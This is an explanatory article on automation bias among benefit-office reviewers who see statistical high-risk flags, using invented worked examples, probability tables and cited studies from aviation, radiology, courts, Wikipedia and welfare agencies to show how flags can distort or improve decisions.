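# Automation bias in welfare eligibility triage: how frontline reviewers treat high-risk flags

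## What does a risk tool do in a benefit office, and what is automation bias?

Eligibility triage means sorting benefit applications into those an office decides at once and those its staff check further. Caseworkers have long done this using their own judgment, but in some offices a statistical model now does part of the sorting. The model gives each application a risk score, which estimates how likely the case is to involve an error, fraud or another unwanted outcome. The software then flags every case whose score passes a set threshold as high-risk. A frontline official, the reviewer, sees the flag and decides or advises on the case. Automation bias here means that the reviewer gives the flag more weight than it deserves.

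Agencies adopt such tools to cut costs, save staff time and prevent fraud and waste, among other reasons, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from two US advocacy groups. The report also points out that fraud by recipients is rare and makes up only a small part of improper spending. If that holds in a given office, a correct flag will more often reflect a paperwork problem, such as a missing payslip or an old address, than fraud.

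### One application, from form to decision

Leila, an invented applicant, applies for income support after losing a cleaning job. She sends in a form, two payslips, a tenancy agreement and a bank statement. The tool computes a score of 0.63 from a handful of fields about her housing, income, savings and earlier benefits. The office has set its threshold at 0.60, so her application gets a flag and goes to an enforcement team instead of the ordinary desk.

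A reviewer on that team reads the file notes, which are the written facts and remarks in the file other than the flag, and decides only whether the case needs investigating. If not, the application goes back to the ordinary desk. Otherwise, a second official investigates and writes an opinion, and a third grants or refuses the benefit. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a Dutch public record of Amsterdam's Smart Check tool, describes this order of steps. A smaller office might give all three jobs to one person, who would then still remember the flag when deciding whether to grant the benefit.

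No step in this sequence rejects Leila automatically, but the flag can still burden her. Investigators in Amsterdam could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. An applicant who has done nothing wrong goes through the same checks.

Somebody has to choose the threshold, which can be a fixed score, as in Leila's case, or a rank. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam ranked its existing benefit recipients by score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation. A cut-off by rank flags the same share of cases every year, whether errors have become more or less common. Some tools show staff a risk tier, such as low, medium or high, instead of the score. A reviewer who sees only "high" cannot tell a case just above the threshold from one far above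 it.

The flag on Leila's file can affect three decisions: whether to examine her application more closely, whether to approve it, and how much to pay her. These decisions are easy to confuse, but the flag affects them to very different degrees.

Most of these tools are meant to help staff decide which cases to check more closely. According to one Dutch municipality's entry in the Algorithm Register, staff use the score only to invite people to an interview, and an employee then judges whether there is a right to the benefit. Approval depends on what the check finds, and the score was available before anyone had checked anything. The score is even less relevant to the amount. Agencies do use automated systems to set benefit levels, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe, but a score for the likelihood of an error gives neither the size of the error nor its direction. Leila may have claimed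 too little. A reviewer who settles an unclear rent figure at the lower amount because the case was "high risk" has let the flag influence a decision it has almost no bearing on.

### What 195 flags contain

Suppose Leila's office receives 1,000 applications, and 100 of them contain a material error, one large enough to change the outcome or the amount. The tool catches 60% of these. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 900 sound applications. (All of these numbers are invented.)

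| | Material error | No material error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 135 | 195 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 765 | 805 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 195 flagged cases, 60 (31%) have an error, compared with 40 of the 805 unflagged cases (5%). Before the tool is run, any single application has a 10% chance of an error, so a flag roughly triples that chance and the lack of a flag halves it. Even so, more than two-thirds of the flagged cases have no error.

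Working in odds gives the same result. Before the flag, the odds of an error are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A flag is four times as common among faulty applications as among sound ones (60% against 15%), so it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9. That is 4 in 13, or about 31%.

The tool is fair for choosing which cases to investigate but bad for deciding which applications to refuse. An office with time for 195 investigations would find about 20 errors if it picked cases at random, and up to 60 if it picked the flagged ones. But if every material error is a case that the office should not approve as it stands, an office that refused every flagged application and approved all the others would make 175 mistakes, of which 135 would be wrong refusals and 40 wrong approvals. An office that approved every application without review would make 100. Refusing on the flag alone is better than approving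 everyone only if a wrong approval is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong refusal (135 divided by 60).

### Two ways to trust a tool too much

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes automation bias among public officials as undue deference to an automated system by people who disregard contradictory information from other sources or do not search thoroughly for it. A reviewer can read evidence that contradicts the flag and dismiss it, or can fail to open the document that contains it.

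The resulting mistakes take two forms. A commission error happens when someone acts on a wrong output. Suppose the tool flagged Leila because it counted a large payment into her account as income. The payment was the deposit from her old flat, and a letter from the landlord in her file shows this. The reviewer would make a commission error by sending her to a full investigation without reading the letter, or by refusing her in spite of it. Each of the office's 135 wrong flags could lead to an error of this kind.

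An omission error happens when a reviewer misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Another applicant, Tomas, gets a low score and no flag, though his payslips name an employer he left off the form. A reviewer who would normally have spotted the second employer skims the file because it looks safe. In the example, this could happen in 40 cases. If office rules send unflagged cases straight to payment with no human check, however, the missed errors result from the procedure and aren't evidence of reviewer bias. Under the Amsterdam procedure, staff could refer an unflagged application for investigation themselves.

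The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and, in *Automation Bias*, used the term for both kinds of error. In a related experiment for NASA, described in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students monitor simulated flight instruments, some of them with an imperfect aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to signal, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts, even though they knew the gauges were always right. Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

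The same aid made people perform worse on the events where it failed but better overall, because it was right on most events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias also occurs with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

### Trusting it too little

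Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means giving a tool's output less weight than it deserves. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between a human's forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, participants predicted how well business students had done, then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

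A risk tool can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong, because a flagged case is still about six times as likely to contain an error as an unflagged one. But a benefit office reviewer who learns how flagged cases turn out will see the tool being wrong more than two times in three, and may well conclude that it is useless. That reaction is a guess from the arithmetic, not a finding.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but the absence of bias does not by itself produce aversion. A person with neither can rely on the tool about as much as they should.

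An override is a reviewer's decision against the tool's output. Closing Leila's flagged case without an investigation would be an override, and so would sending Tomas's unflagged case to the enforcement team. Approving Leila after a full investigation would not be, at least where the tool recommends only a check, because she was checked. Managers like to measure overrides because they are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret without the outcomes. A reviewer who knew the truth about every file would override 135 of the 195 flags, or 69%, so a high override rate may reflect aversion to the tool or excellent judgment.

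### Whose bias?

The word "bias" causes some confusion here because people also use it for a fault in the model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc distinguish two problems: algorithms can learn and repeat systematic bias from historical data, and people can process an algorithm's output in a biased way.

Suppose that, of the 900 sound applications among the 1,000, 300 come from people born abroad and 600 from people born in the country, and that the tool wrongly flags 25% of the first group and 10% of the second. That makes 75 and 60 wrong flags, the same total of 135 as before. This disparity exists before any reviewer opens a file. Careful reviewers could correct much of it, while reviewers with automation bias would pass it on to applicants almost unchanged. Reviewers could also add a disparity of their own, even if the tool treated both groups equally, by believing flags on foreign-born applicants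 and doubting the rest, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Fixing the tool and training the reviewers therefore address separate problems.

### How much weight does a flag deserve?

Every definition so far uses a word like "undue" or "deserves", because following a flag is not a bias in itself. A good flag carries information, and a reviewer who treated flagged and unflagged cases exactly alike would be ignoring it.

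Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, make the standard precise. They compare people with someone who updates beliefs correctly by the rules of probability, and who therefore cannot do worse on average for having an extra piece of information. Automation bias is then putting too much weight on the AI's information relative to one's own, and putting too little is what they call automation neglect. A simplified version of the idea fits Leila's case:

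odds of an error = 1/9 × 4^w × n

The 1/9 is the odds before the flag, the 4 is the strength of the flag, and *w* is the weight the reviewer gives the flag, where 1 is correct. The *n* represents the evidence in the file. Suppose that, among flagged cases, a letter like her landlord's is eight times as common in sound applications as in faulty ones. Then *n* is 1 before the reviewer reads the letter and 1/8 afterward.

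| Weight on the flag (*w*) | Reviewer's estimate before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 10% | 1% |
| 1 (correct) | 31% | 5% |
| 2 (double weight) | 64% | 18% |

A reviewer who gives the flag the correct weight starts out suspicious, but after reading the letter is only about as suspicious as they would be of an ordinary unflagged case. A reviewer who doubles that weight starts out thinking an error is more likely than not, and after reading the letter is still more than three times as suspicious as the evidence warrants. The formula also shows that not reading the letter is a separate failing, because a reviewer who weighs the flag correctly but never opens the letter still puts the chance of an error at 31%.

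A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. If the reviewer notices the large payment on the bank statement and treats it as new grounds for suspicion, it counts twice, because the tool had already scored it. Agarwal and colleagues found something similar among 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but on average the radiologists did no better when they saw them. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, though both came from the same image.

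Much research uses a simpler definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under this definition, an office that investigated all 195 flagged cases would have over-relied 135 times, even if a 31% chance of an error was ample reason to investigate. Whether a decision counts as over-reliance therefore depends on how the case turned out, which the reviewer could not have known.

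Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to it on related grounds in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They look only at cases where the person's own judgment differs from the AI's recommendation, and measure how often the person goes with the AI. A person over-relies if they do so more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would. The researchers treat failing to tell good advice from bad as a separate problem. A reviewer who dismisses 95 of the 195 flags might have the right number but the wrong flags, and telling them to trust the tool less, or more, would not help.

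Their method requires knowing what the person would have decided before seeing the recommendation. A researcher can ask in an experiment, but no such record exists in an office where the flag appears as soon as the file opens.

The gap also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect this duty to be hard to enforce, because proving the bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions. If the third official refuses Leila, the file will show the flag and the refusal, but not whether the same official would have refused her without the flag.

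## How can a high-risk flag change a reviewer's decision?

Suppose the official who refused Leila would have approved her if the file had carried no flag. The flag could have changed what the official believed about her application, how much of the file they read, or what they stood to lose by approving her. Several of these effects can occur at once, and not all are automation bias. Researchers have studied most of them in hospitals, courts and online communities, but very little in benefit offices.

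### Learning from the flag

The most innocent explanation for a changed decision is that the reviewer learned something from the flag. In Leila's office, a flag multiplies the odds of a material error by 4, a multiplier statisticians call the flag's likelihood ratio. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises the chance of an error from 10% to 31%. For an unflagged application, the likelihood ratio is 40% to 85%, or about 0.47, and the chance of an error falls to 5%.

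A reviewer who reasons like this will check flagged files more closely, refuse more of them and approve the rest more readily. The reviewer is justified in updating on the flag and still weighs other evidence, so the landlord's letter brings the estimate for Leila down to 5%.

In experiments, people often give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues found this among radiologists, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same tendency in another experiment. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two chatbots. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI's information only a little over a quarter of the weight they should have. So a reviewer who sees a flag will not necessarily overreact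 to it. An official warning on a benefit file may carry more authority than a chatbot's answer to a quiz question, but that is a guess.

### Counting the same fact twice

Now suppose the reviewer reads a file note recording the large payment into Leila's account. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that the tool flagged her only because of that payment. The flag and the note then carry the same information.

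A reviewer who doesn't realise this will treat the note as a second piece of evidence, as strong as the flag, and multiply the odds by 4 again. The odds become 16 to 9, which is 16 cases in 25, or 64%. The reviewer now thinks an error is more likely than not, despite having learned nothing new since the estimate was 31%.

Counting the same evidence twice also makes unflagged files look safer than they are. This happens when a tidy bank statement helps to produce a low score and the reviewer then reads the statement and treats it as further reassurance.

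| Estimated chance of an error | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool runs | 10% | 10% |
| After seeing whether there is a flag | 31% | 5% |
| After counting the same fact again | 64% | 2% |

A reviewer who gave the flag double weight would also arrive at 64%, but the reviewer in this case trusts the flag as much as it deserves. This reviewer needs to know what went into the score, and knowing how accurate the tool is would not help.

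In real files, the reviewer usually already has some, but not all, of the evidence behind a flag. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has the overlap. People can miss this overlap, as when a physician fails to see that an AI recommendation already takes the key test results into account. In the paper's model, advice helps only if the new information in it outweighs the harm from misusing it. For a person who misses the overlap, a weak tool with moderate overlap leads to worse decisions than no tool at all. When the overlap is high, it is always best for either the person or the tool to decide alone.

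Distrust of the flag can partly cancel this error, as Kong and colleagues show in a later version of the model. If Leila's reviewer gave the flag half its proper weight but counted the note in full, the estimate would be 47%. A reviewer who ignored the flag and read only the note would get 31%, the right answer. Persuading either reviewer to trust the tool more would make their estimate worse.

Benefit tools use much of the same information that reviewers read, such as income, savings and housing, so the overlap is probably large. It is therefore plausible that reviewers count this information twice, once from the file and once through the flag, but this is untested. The best evidence of double counting still comes from radiologists, because the overlap in the chatbot data was too small to show how well people accounted for it.

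### Starting from the score

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the first number one sees, even if that number is irrelevant. Leila's score was 0.63. A reviewer might read that as a 63% chance of an error, although only 31% of flagged applications in her office contain one. After reading the landlord's letter, a reviewer who had never seen the flag would put the chance at about 1%. A reviewer who averaged that estimate with the score would arrive at 32%, but the correct figure is 5%.

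A low score can make a reviewer less sure of an error. Suppose Tomas has a score of 0.08, but his payslips name an employer he left off the form. A reviewer who notices the second employer might be 60% sure of an error, and averaging that with the score's 8% would lower the estimate to 34%.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Their second answers gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, so these weights don't by themselves show bias. The better evidence of anchoring is that the AI's estimate still influenced the specialists when it was poor, though less strongly.

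The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of a 25% cut-off that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a specialist who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing the AI's incorrect estimate. In another 29, a specialist who had been wrong alone switched to the right side after seeing the AI's correct estimate. Even so, the specialists' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI.

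These specialists had formed their own view first, whereas a benefit reviewer who sees the flag as soon as the file opens has not, so the flag might influence the reviewer more. But a flag without a score gives the reviewer no number to start from. Researchers have also yet to test anchoring on risk scores in benefit work.

### Reading less of the file

Some reviewers may use the flag instead of reading the file. They would send Leila to an investigator without opening the landlord's letter, and pass Tomas without comparing his payslips with his form. Flagged and unflagged files would both get less time than before. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists treat automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, and suggest that experts could look for signs of it in the time stamps on decisions.

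*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a breast-screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to about 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from about 82% to about 46% among very experienced ones. The paper also mentions older research in which wrong computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had caught unaided. These results show that people followed bad advice, but they don't show whether people stopped looking carefully or studied the image and then deferred.

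An office can also narrow the search on purpose by using a tool that marks a particular item in a file, such as the rent figure, instead of marking the whole case as high-risk. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the main US food-benefit programme, assumes that reviewers check only the marked items in such a file. This saves time, and an alternative that mixed item checks with ordinary reviews generally left more payment errors uncorrected for the same staff hours. But checking only the marked items means reviewers can miss other errors in a flagged file. The simulation did not test how real reviewers would behave.

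### Searching harder

A flag can also make a reviewer examine a file more thoroughly and so find more faults. Suppose that 20% of flagged files and 20% of unflagged files contain a small fault, such as a missing payslip. Reviewers catch a quarter of these faults in an ordinary read and three-quarters in a full investigation. If only the flagged files are fully investigated, reviewers will find a fault in 15% of them and in 5% of the unflagged files. An office that judged the tool by those figures would wrongly take the difference as evidence that the tool was working well.

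A high-risk flag can lead a reviewer to search a file more closely and find real faults, even if the reviewer has no mistaken beliefs about the case. A reviewer who acts on such a fault may be applying the rules correctly, but the result is unfair because applicants with the same fault and no flag get their money without questions.

In Rotterdam, a high risk score could lead to a closer search, which could uncover more faults. Lighthouse Reports found that investigators checked only the documents of some people selected by the city's risk score, but visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. But nobody searched a comparable group of low-scoring recipients equally hard, so we can't tell from these accounts how many of the faults were found only because of the extra searching.

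Wikipedia allows a cleaner measurement, though the stakes are far lower. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) examines a system that flags edits as possibly damaging when a model's score passes a threshold. It compares edits just below the threshold with nearly identical ones just above it, across 23 language editions. Volunteers reversed about 6% of the edits just below the lowest threshold and about 17% of those just above it. At the next threshold, the share rose from about 25% to about 47%.

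Other editors did not undo more of the volunteers' reversals when the edits had been flagged. More undoing would be expected if volunteers had reversed flagged edits without looking at them properly. This suggests that the flags mostly drew attention to real damage, although the other editors may have seen the same flags and deferred to them too. It also suggests that about one in ten of the edits just below the lowest threshold survived only because they had no flag.

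The jump at that threshold was larger for registered editors (from 4.6% to 14.3%) than for unregistered ones (from 13.5% to 19.2%). Volunteers already watched unregistered editors closely, so a flag made less difference. But a comparison of editors with and without a profile page showed the opposite pattern, so flags don't always matter less for editors who are already watched closely.

### When disagreeing has a price

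A reviewer can follow a flag without believing it. If closing a flagged case takes a supervisor's signature and a written reason, while referring it takes one click, some reviewers will refer cases they think are sound. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has this kind of supervisor rule in child-protection screening. Such a rule makes reviewers stricter with flagged cases, but doesn't change how they treat unflagged ones unless the office also requires a signature to investigate someone the tool rated as low-risk.

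Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, describe work by McLaughlin and Spiess in which fear of an audit or legal liability gives decision-makers a reason not to depart from a recommendation. A signature rule could plausibly affect benefit decisions, but this is untested.

Blame can have a similar effect without a formal rule. An audit may uncover a wrong approval and show that the reviewer ignored a flag. A wrong refusal may never come to light unless the applicant appeals, and the reviewer can then point to the flag. If the odds that a flagged application is unsound are 4 to 9, a reviewer who has seen only the flag and cares only about avoiding blame will refuse it once a wrong approval brings more than 2.25 times as much blame as a wrong refusal. For an unflagged application, the threshold is about 19 times. If a wrong approval brings five times as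 much blame, this reviewer will refuse every flagged applicant and approve everyone else, despite knowing that most flagged applications are sound.

After reading the landlord's letter in the file, the reviewer would refuse Leila only if the blame for a wrong approval were more than 18 times as great as the blame for a wrong refusal. Fear of blame therefore does the most damage when the file contains little other evidence or the reviewer doesn't look for any.

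The evidence on blame is indirect. According to Arni and Körtner, Albright found that bail judges follow algorithmic recommendations partly because doing so shields them from blame if a defendant reoffends. Arni and Körtner's own field experiment, in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, is closer to benefit work. In it, 86 caseworkers dealt with 3,183 newly unemployed people and, for a random half of them, saw a prediction of how long the person would be out of work. When caseworkers saw the prediction, they hardly changed their use of sanctions, but they were more likely to arrange an early second meeting with people whom the tool expected to find work quickly. Managers had hoped they would give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

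Arni and Körtner explain this with a model of blame. If someone with a good prediction stays unemployed, a supervisor will suspect the caseworker, so the caseworker works to make the prediction come true. The experiment did not measure blame, and the decision was about meetings, not eligibility. Still, the model makes it harder to predict how reviewers will treat low-risk cases. A low score could make a reviewer more careful if supervisors ask why an "easy" case went wrong, but it will make the reviewer less careful if they accept "the tool didn't flag it" as an excuse. No study has tested whether reviewers in benefit work fear wrong approvals more than wrong refusals.

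Risk scores seem to have little effect on judges, who have more independence than most benefit reviewers. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found that judges often overrode the scores, which had modest effects at most. They found no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, judges agreed with the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates were about the same whether or not they saw it. The 70% agreement rate doesn't show how much the tool influenced judges, because they might have reached the same decisions without it.

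### Strict and careless at the same time

Workload affects nearly all the ways a flag can change a decision. Rosbach and colleagues gave their specialists a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The weight the specialists gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. The AI led them away from a correct answer 19 times in 280 in both conditions, but their average error on those occasions rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under the countdown. The researchers acknowledge that a countdown is a poor substitute for the pressure of a backlog of files.

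Workload pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that some overloaded users rely on the AI while others avoid it because it adds to their work, and that nobody yet knows why people differ. A benefit reviewer with too many files could therefore either rely on a high-risk flag or avoid using it.

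A high-risk flag can change even an unbiased reviewer's decisions by changing how much time each file gets. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 40 files, or 12 minutes per file. If eight files are flagged and the reviewer spends 30 minutes on each, only seven and a half minutes remain for each of the other 32. The reviewer then finds more faults in the flagged files and overlooks more in the rest. These numbers are only an illustration, and the size of the effect in benefit offices is unknown.

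Double counting also raises the reviewer's estimate of risk for flagged files and lowers it for unflagged ones. Fear of blame can make reviewers more cautious with flagged files and less cautious with unflagged ones, at least where a low score works as an excuse. The students in Skitka's flight simulation made both kinds of mistake with the same aid, following its wrong prompts and missing events it failed to signal.

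Wrong refusals prompted by a flag and wrong approvals prompted by the absence of one can cancel out in an office's approval total. If reviewers start to refuse 20 sound applications because they were flagged, and to approve 20 faulty ones because they were not, the total stays the same. A manager who watches only that total will not see the 40 additional wrong decisions.

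## If reviewers approve fewer high-risk cases, is that automation bias?

A manager learns more from approvals broken down by risk tier than from the total alone. Suppose an office decides 10,000 applications in a year, and its tool flags 2,000 as high-risk and rates the rest as low-risk. Reviewers approve 45% of the high-risk applications and 85% of the low-risk ones. The approval gap, the low-risk rate minus the high-risk rate, is 40 percentage points. Chance can't explain a gap that large across this many cases, though it is a serious problem in small pilots.

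A tool that works at all will put weaker applications in the high-risk tier, so even reviewers who had never heard of the tool would approve fewer of them. The gap in approval rates therefore doesn't by itself show that reviewers defer to the flag.

### Two worlds with the same figures

In World A, reviewers ignore the flag and judge every application by its file notes. They approve fewer high-risk cases because those files contain more unexplained deposits and missing payslips. In World B, reviewers don't read the notes. They approve 45% of flagged applications and 85% of the rest, choosing more or less arbitrarily within each tier.

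The two worlds produce identical approval figures until the office hides the flag.

| | High-risk cases approved | Low-risk cases approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either world, flag shown | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 6,800 of 8,000 (85%) | 40 points |
| World A, flag hidden | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 6,800 of 8,000 (85%) | 40 points |
| World B, flag hidden | 1,540 of 2,000 (77%) | 6,160 of 8,000 (77%) | 0 points |

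Nothing changes in World A, because the reviewers weren't using the flag. In World B, they can no longer tell the tiers apart. If they still approve 7,700 applications in all, they will approve about 77% of each tier.

The approval gap therefore has two parts:

gap with the flag shown = gap with the flag hidden + change in the gap from showing the flag

The first part reflects the note-risk correlation: cases with higher risk scores also tend to have more unfavourable file notes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's simple framework for courts helps explain it. A risk tool predicts from recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge can use those facts too, along with information the tool lacks, such as an expression of remorse, and may also react to irrelevant cues. Because the tool and the judge share the recorded facts, they will often agree even if the judge never sees the score.

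The second part comes from the flag effect, which is the change in decisions caused by showing the flag on the same case. In World B, showing the flag lowers high-risk approvals by 32 points and raises low-risk approvals by 8, which together make up the 40-point gap. Real offices probably fall between the two worlds. If hiding the flag produced approval rates of 61% and 81%, half of the gap would come from the notes and half from the flag.

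For this test to work, the office must also hide the result for low-risk cases. Otherwise an unflagged file could be either low-risk or high-risk with its flag hidden, and reviewers would treat both as safe. In *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in child protection, the researchers encouraged teams without access to the tool to write "No Score" in the record.

### The same split in a real court

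The randomised bail trial mentioned earlier, in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides real figures for both parts. Court staff gave a judge the tool's recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen effectively at random. The judge either demanded cash bail or granted a signature bond, the lenient option, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the decisions in 1,891 cases. The table shows how often the judge granted a signature bond.

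| | Tool recommended cash bail | Tool recommended a signature bond | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 195 of 344 (57%) | 510 of 599 (85%) | about 28 points |
| Recommendation shown | 162 of 335 (48%) | 543 of 613 (89%) | about 40 points |

About 70% of the 40-point gap existed when the judge had not seen the recommendation, so showing it accounted for about 12 points. An observer who had only the bottom row might have attributed the whole gap to the tool.

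Even those 12 points did not show up in the total. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group, because extra leniency where the tool recommended it offset extra strictness elsewhere. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, accordingly found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found that harsher decisions went with higher scores in both groups, which is the note-risk correlation again.

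These are interim results about one judge and a different kind of decision, so the 70% is weak evidence of what a benefit office would find. The printout listed the arrestee's age and criminal history alongside the scores, so some of the 12 points may come from having those facts to hand rather than from the recommendation.

### When does a flag effect count as bias?

An office can hide the flag from reviewers to test whether it changes their decisions. To show automation bias, the office must also find that the changes make decisions worse, because a good flag should change some decisions.

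Suppose 30% of the high-risk applications and 5% of the low-risk ones contain a material error, roughly the rates in Leila's office. Suppose also that the office should refuse those applications and approve the rest. When World B's reviewers see the flag, they approve 640 fewer high-risk applications and 640 more low-risk ones than they do without it. Their mistakes change as follows.

| Change from showing the flag | High-risk | Low-risk | All cases |
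|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | +448 | −608 | −160 |
| Wrong approvals | −192 | +32 | −160 |
| All mistakes | +256 | −576 | −320 |

The reviewers make 2,840 mistakes without the flag and 2,520 with it. They are careless, since they never open the notes, but hiding the flag wouldn't make them more careful and would add 320 mistakes. A manager who examined only the high-risk tier would conclude that hiding the flag reduces mistakes, because reviewers make more mistakes in that tier when they see the flag.

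An office's reviewers might behave as in World A when the flag is hidden and as in World B when they can see it. Without the flag, they read the notes. If the notes let them recognise every faulty application, their only mistakes are 1,300 wrong refusals, because this strict office refuses 2,300 applications and only 1,000 are faulty. With the flag, they stop reading the notes and make 2,520 mistakes. This is automation bias, but a test that compared only approval rates would not detect it, because the rates are 45% and 85% whether or not reviewers see the flag.

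An office therefore needs to know which decisions were right. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if, for example, the judge granted a signature bond to someone who then missed court, or demanded cash from someone who would have turned up. The judge's error rate was about the same with or without the recommendation, so although the trial is evidence that the recommendation influenced the judge, it isn't evidence of automation bias.

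### What the office never learns

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes why it is hard to count the detained defendants who would have returned to court. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. Benefit offices have the same problem. If an office refuses a sound application, it may never find out unless the applicant appeals. It may also never learn of errors in claims it paid without checking.

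Uneven checking makes this worse. Checking flagged cases more closely than others turns up extra faults in them. An office that mistakes those faults for proof that the tool is accurate will also conclude that its reviewers were right to follow the flag.

The office's own actions can change the outcome too. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) studies this in child-welfare screening, where an investigation can prevent the harm that the tool predicted, so that a good prediction looks like a false alarm. Something similar happens in a benefit office when a reviewer phones a flagged applicant, gets the missing payslip and records no error.

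Standard statistical adjustments for unrepresentative samples may not help much here. According to De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, they often fail even when the data include everything that mattered to the decision. This could happen if reviewers refuse every application with a certain feature, because there are then no approved ones to learn from, however an analyst weights the rest.

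Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that showing the flag at random solves part of the problem. Suppose an office takes 2,000 high-risk applications, shows the flag on a random half, and later audits every application it approved.

| | Flag hidden | Flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and sound | 610 | 410 |
| Approved and faulty | 160 | 40 |
| Refused, truth unknown | 230 | 550 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

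Nobody knows how many of the refused applications were sound. But chance decided which files showed the flag, so the two halves should contain about the same number of sound applications. If reviewers approved 200 fewer sound applications when they saw the flag, they must also have refused 200 more. In general:

change in wrong refusals = −(change in correct approvals)

Here the flag prevented 120 wrong approvals and caused 200 wrong refusals. The flag made decisions on high-risk cases worse overall unless a wrong approval is more than 1.67 times as bad as a wrong refusal (200 divided by 120). The office can calculate this without identifying the 200 applicants. It would have to repeat the calculation for low-risk cases, since a flag can do harm in one tier and more good in the other.

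The method assumes that showing the flag affects the outcome only through the reviewer's decision. That assumption fails if auditors who see the flag check those files more closely, or if a reviewer tells applicants about the flag and they correct their forms.

### Why comparing similar files can mislead

An office that won't hide the flag may instead compare high-risk and low-risk files with equally unfavourable notes. If reviewers still approve fewer of the high-risk files, the remaining gap would seem to come from the flag, provided that reviewers wrote none of the notes after seeing it.

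In one version of World B, the flag affects decisions through the notes reviewers write. When the flag is hidden, reviewers write an unfavourable remark, such as "income unclear", in 20% of files in each tier. When they can see it, they write one in 60% of high-risk files and 10% of low-risk files. They then decide by the remark alone, approving 13% of files with one and 93% of files without one.

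| Approved with the flag shown | High-risk | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Files with an unfavourable remark | 156 of 1,200 (13%) | 104 of 800 (13%) |
| Files without one | 744 of 800 (93%) | 6,696 of 7,200 (93%) |
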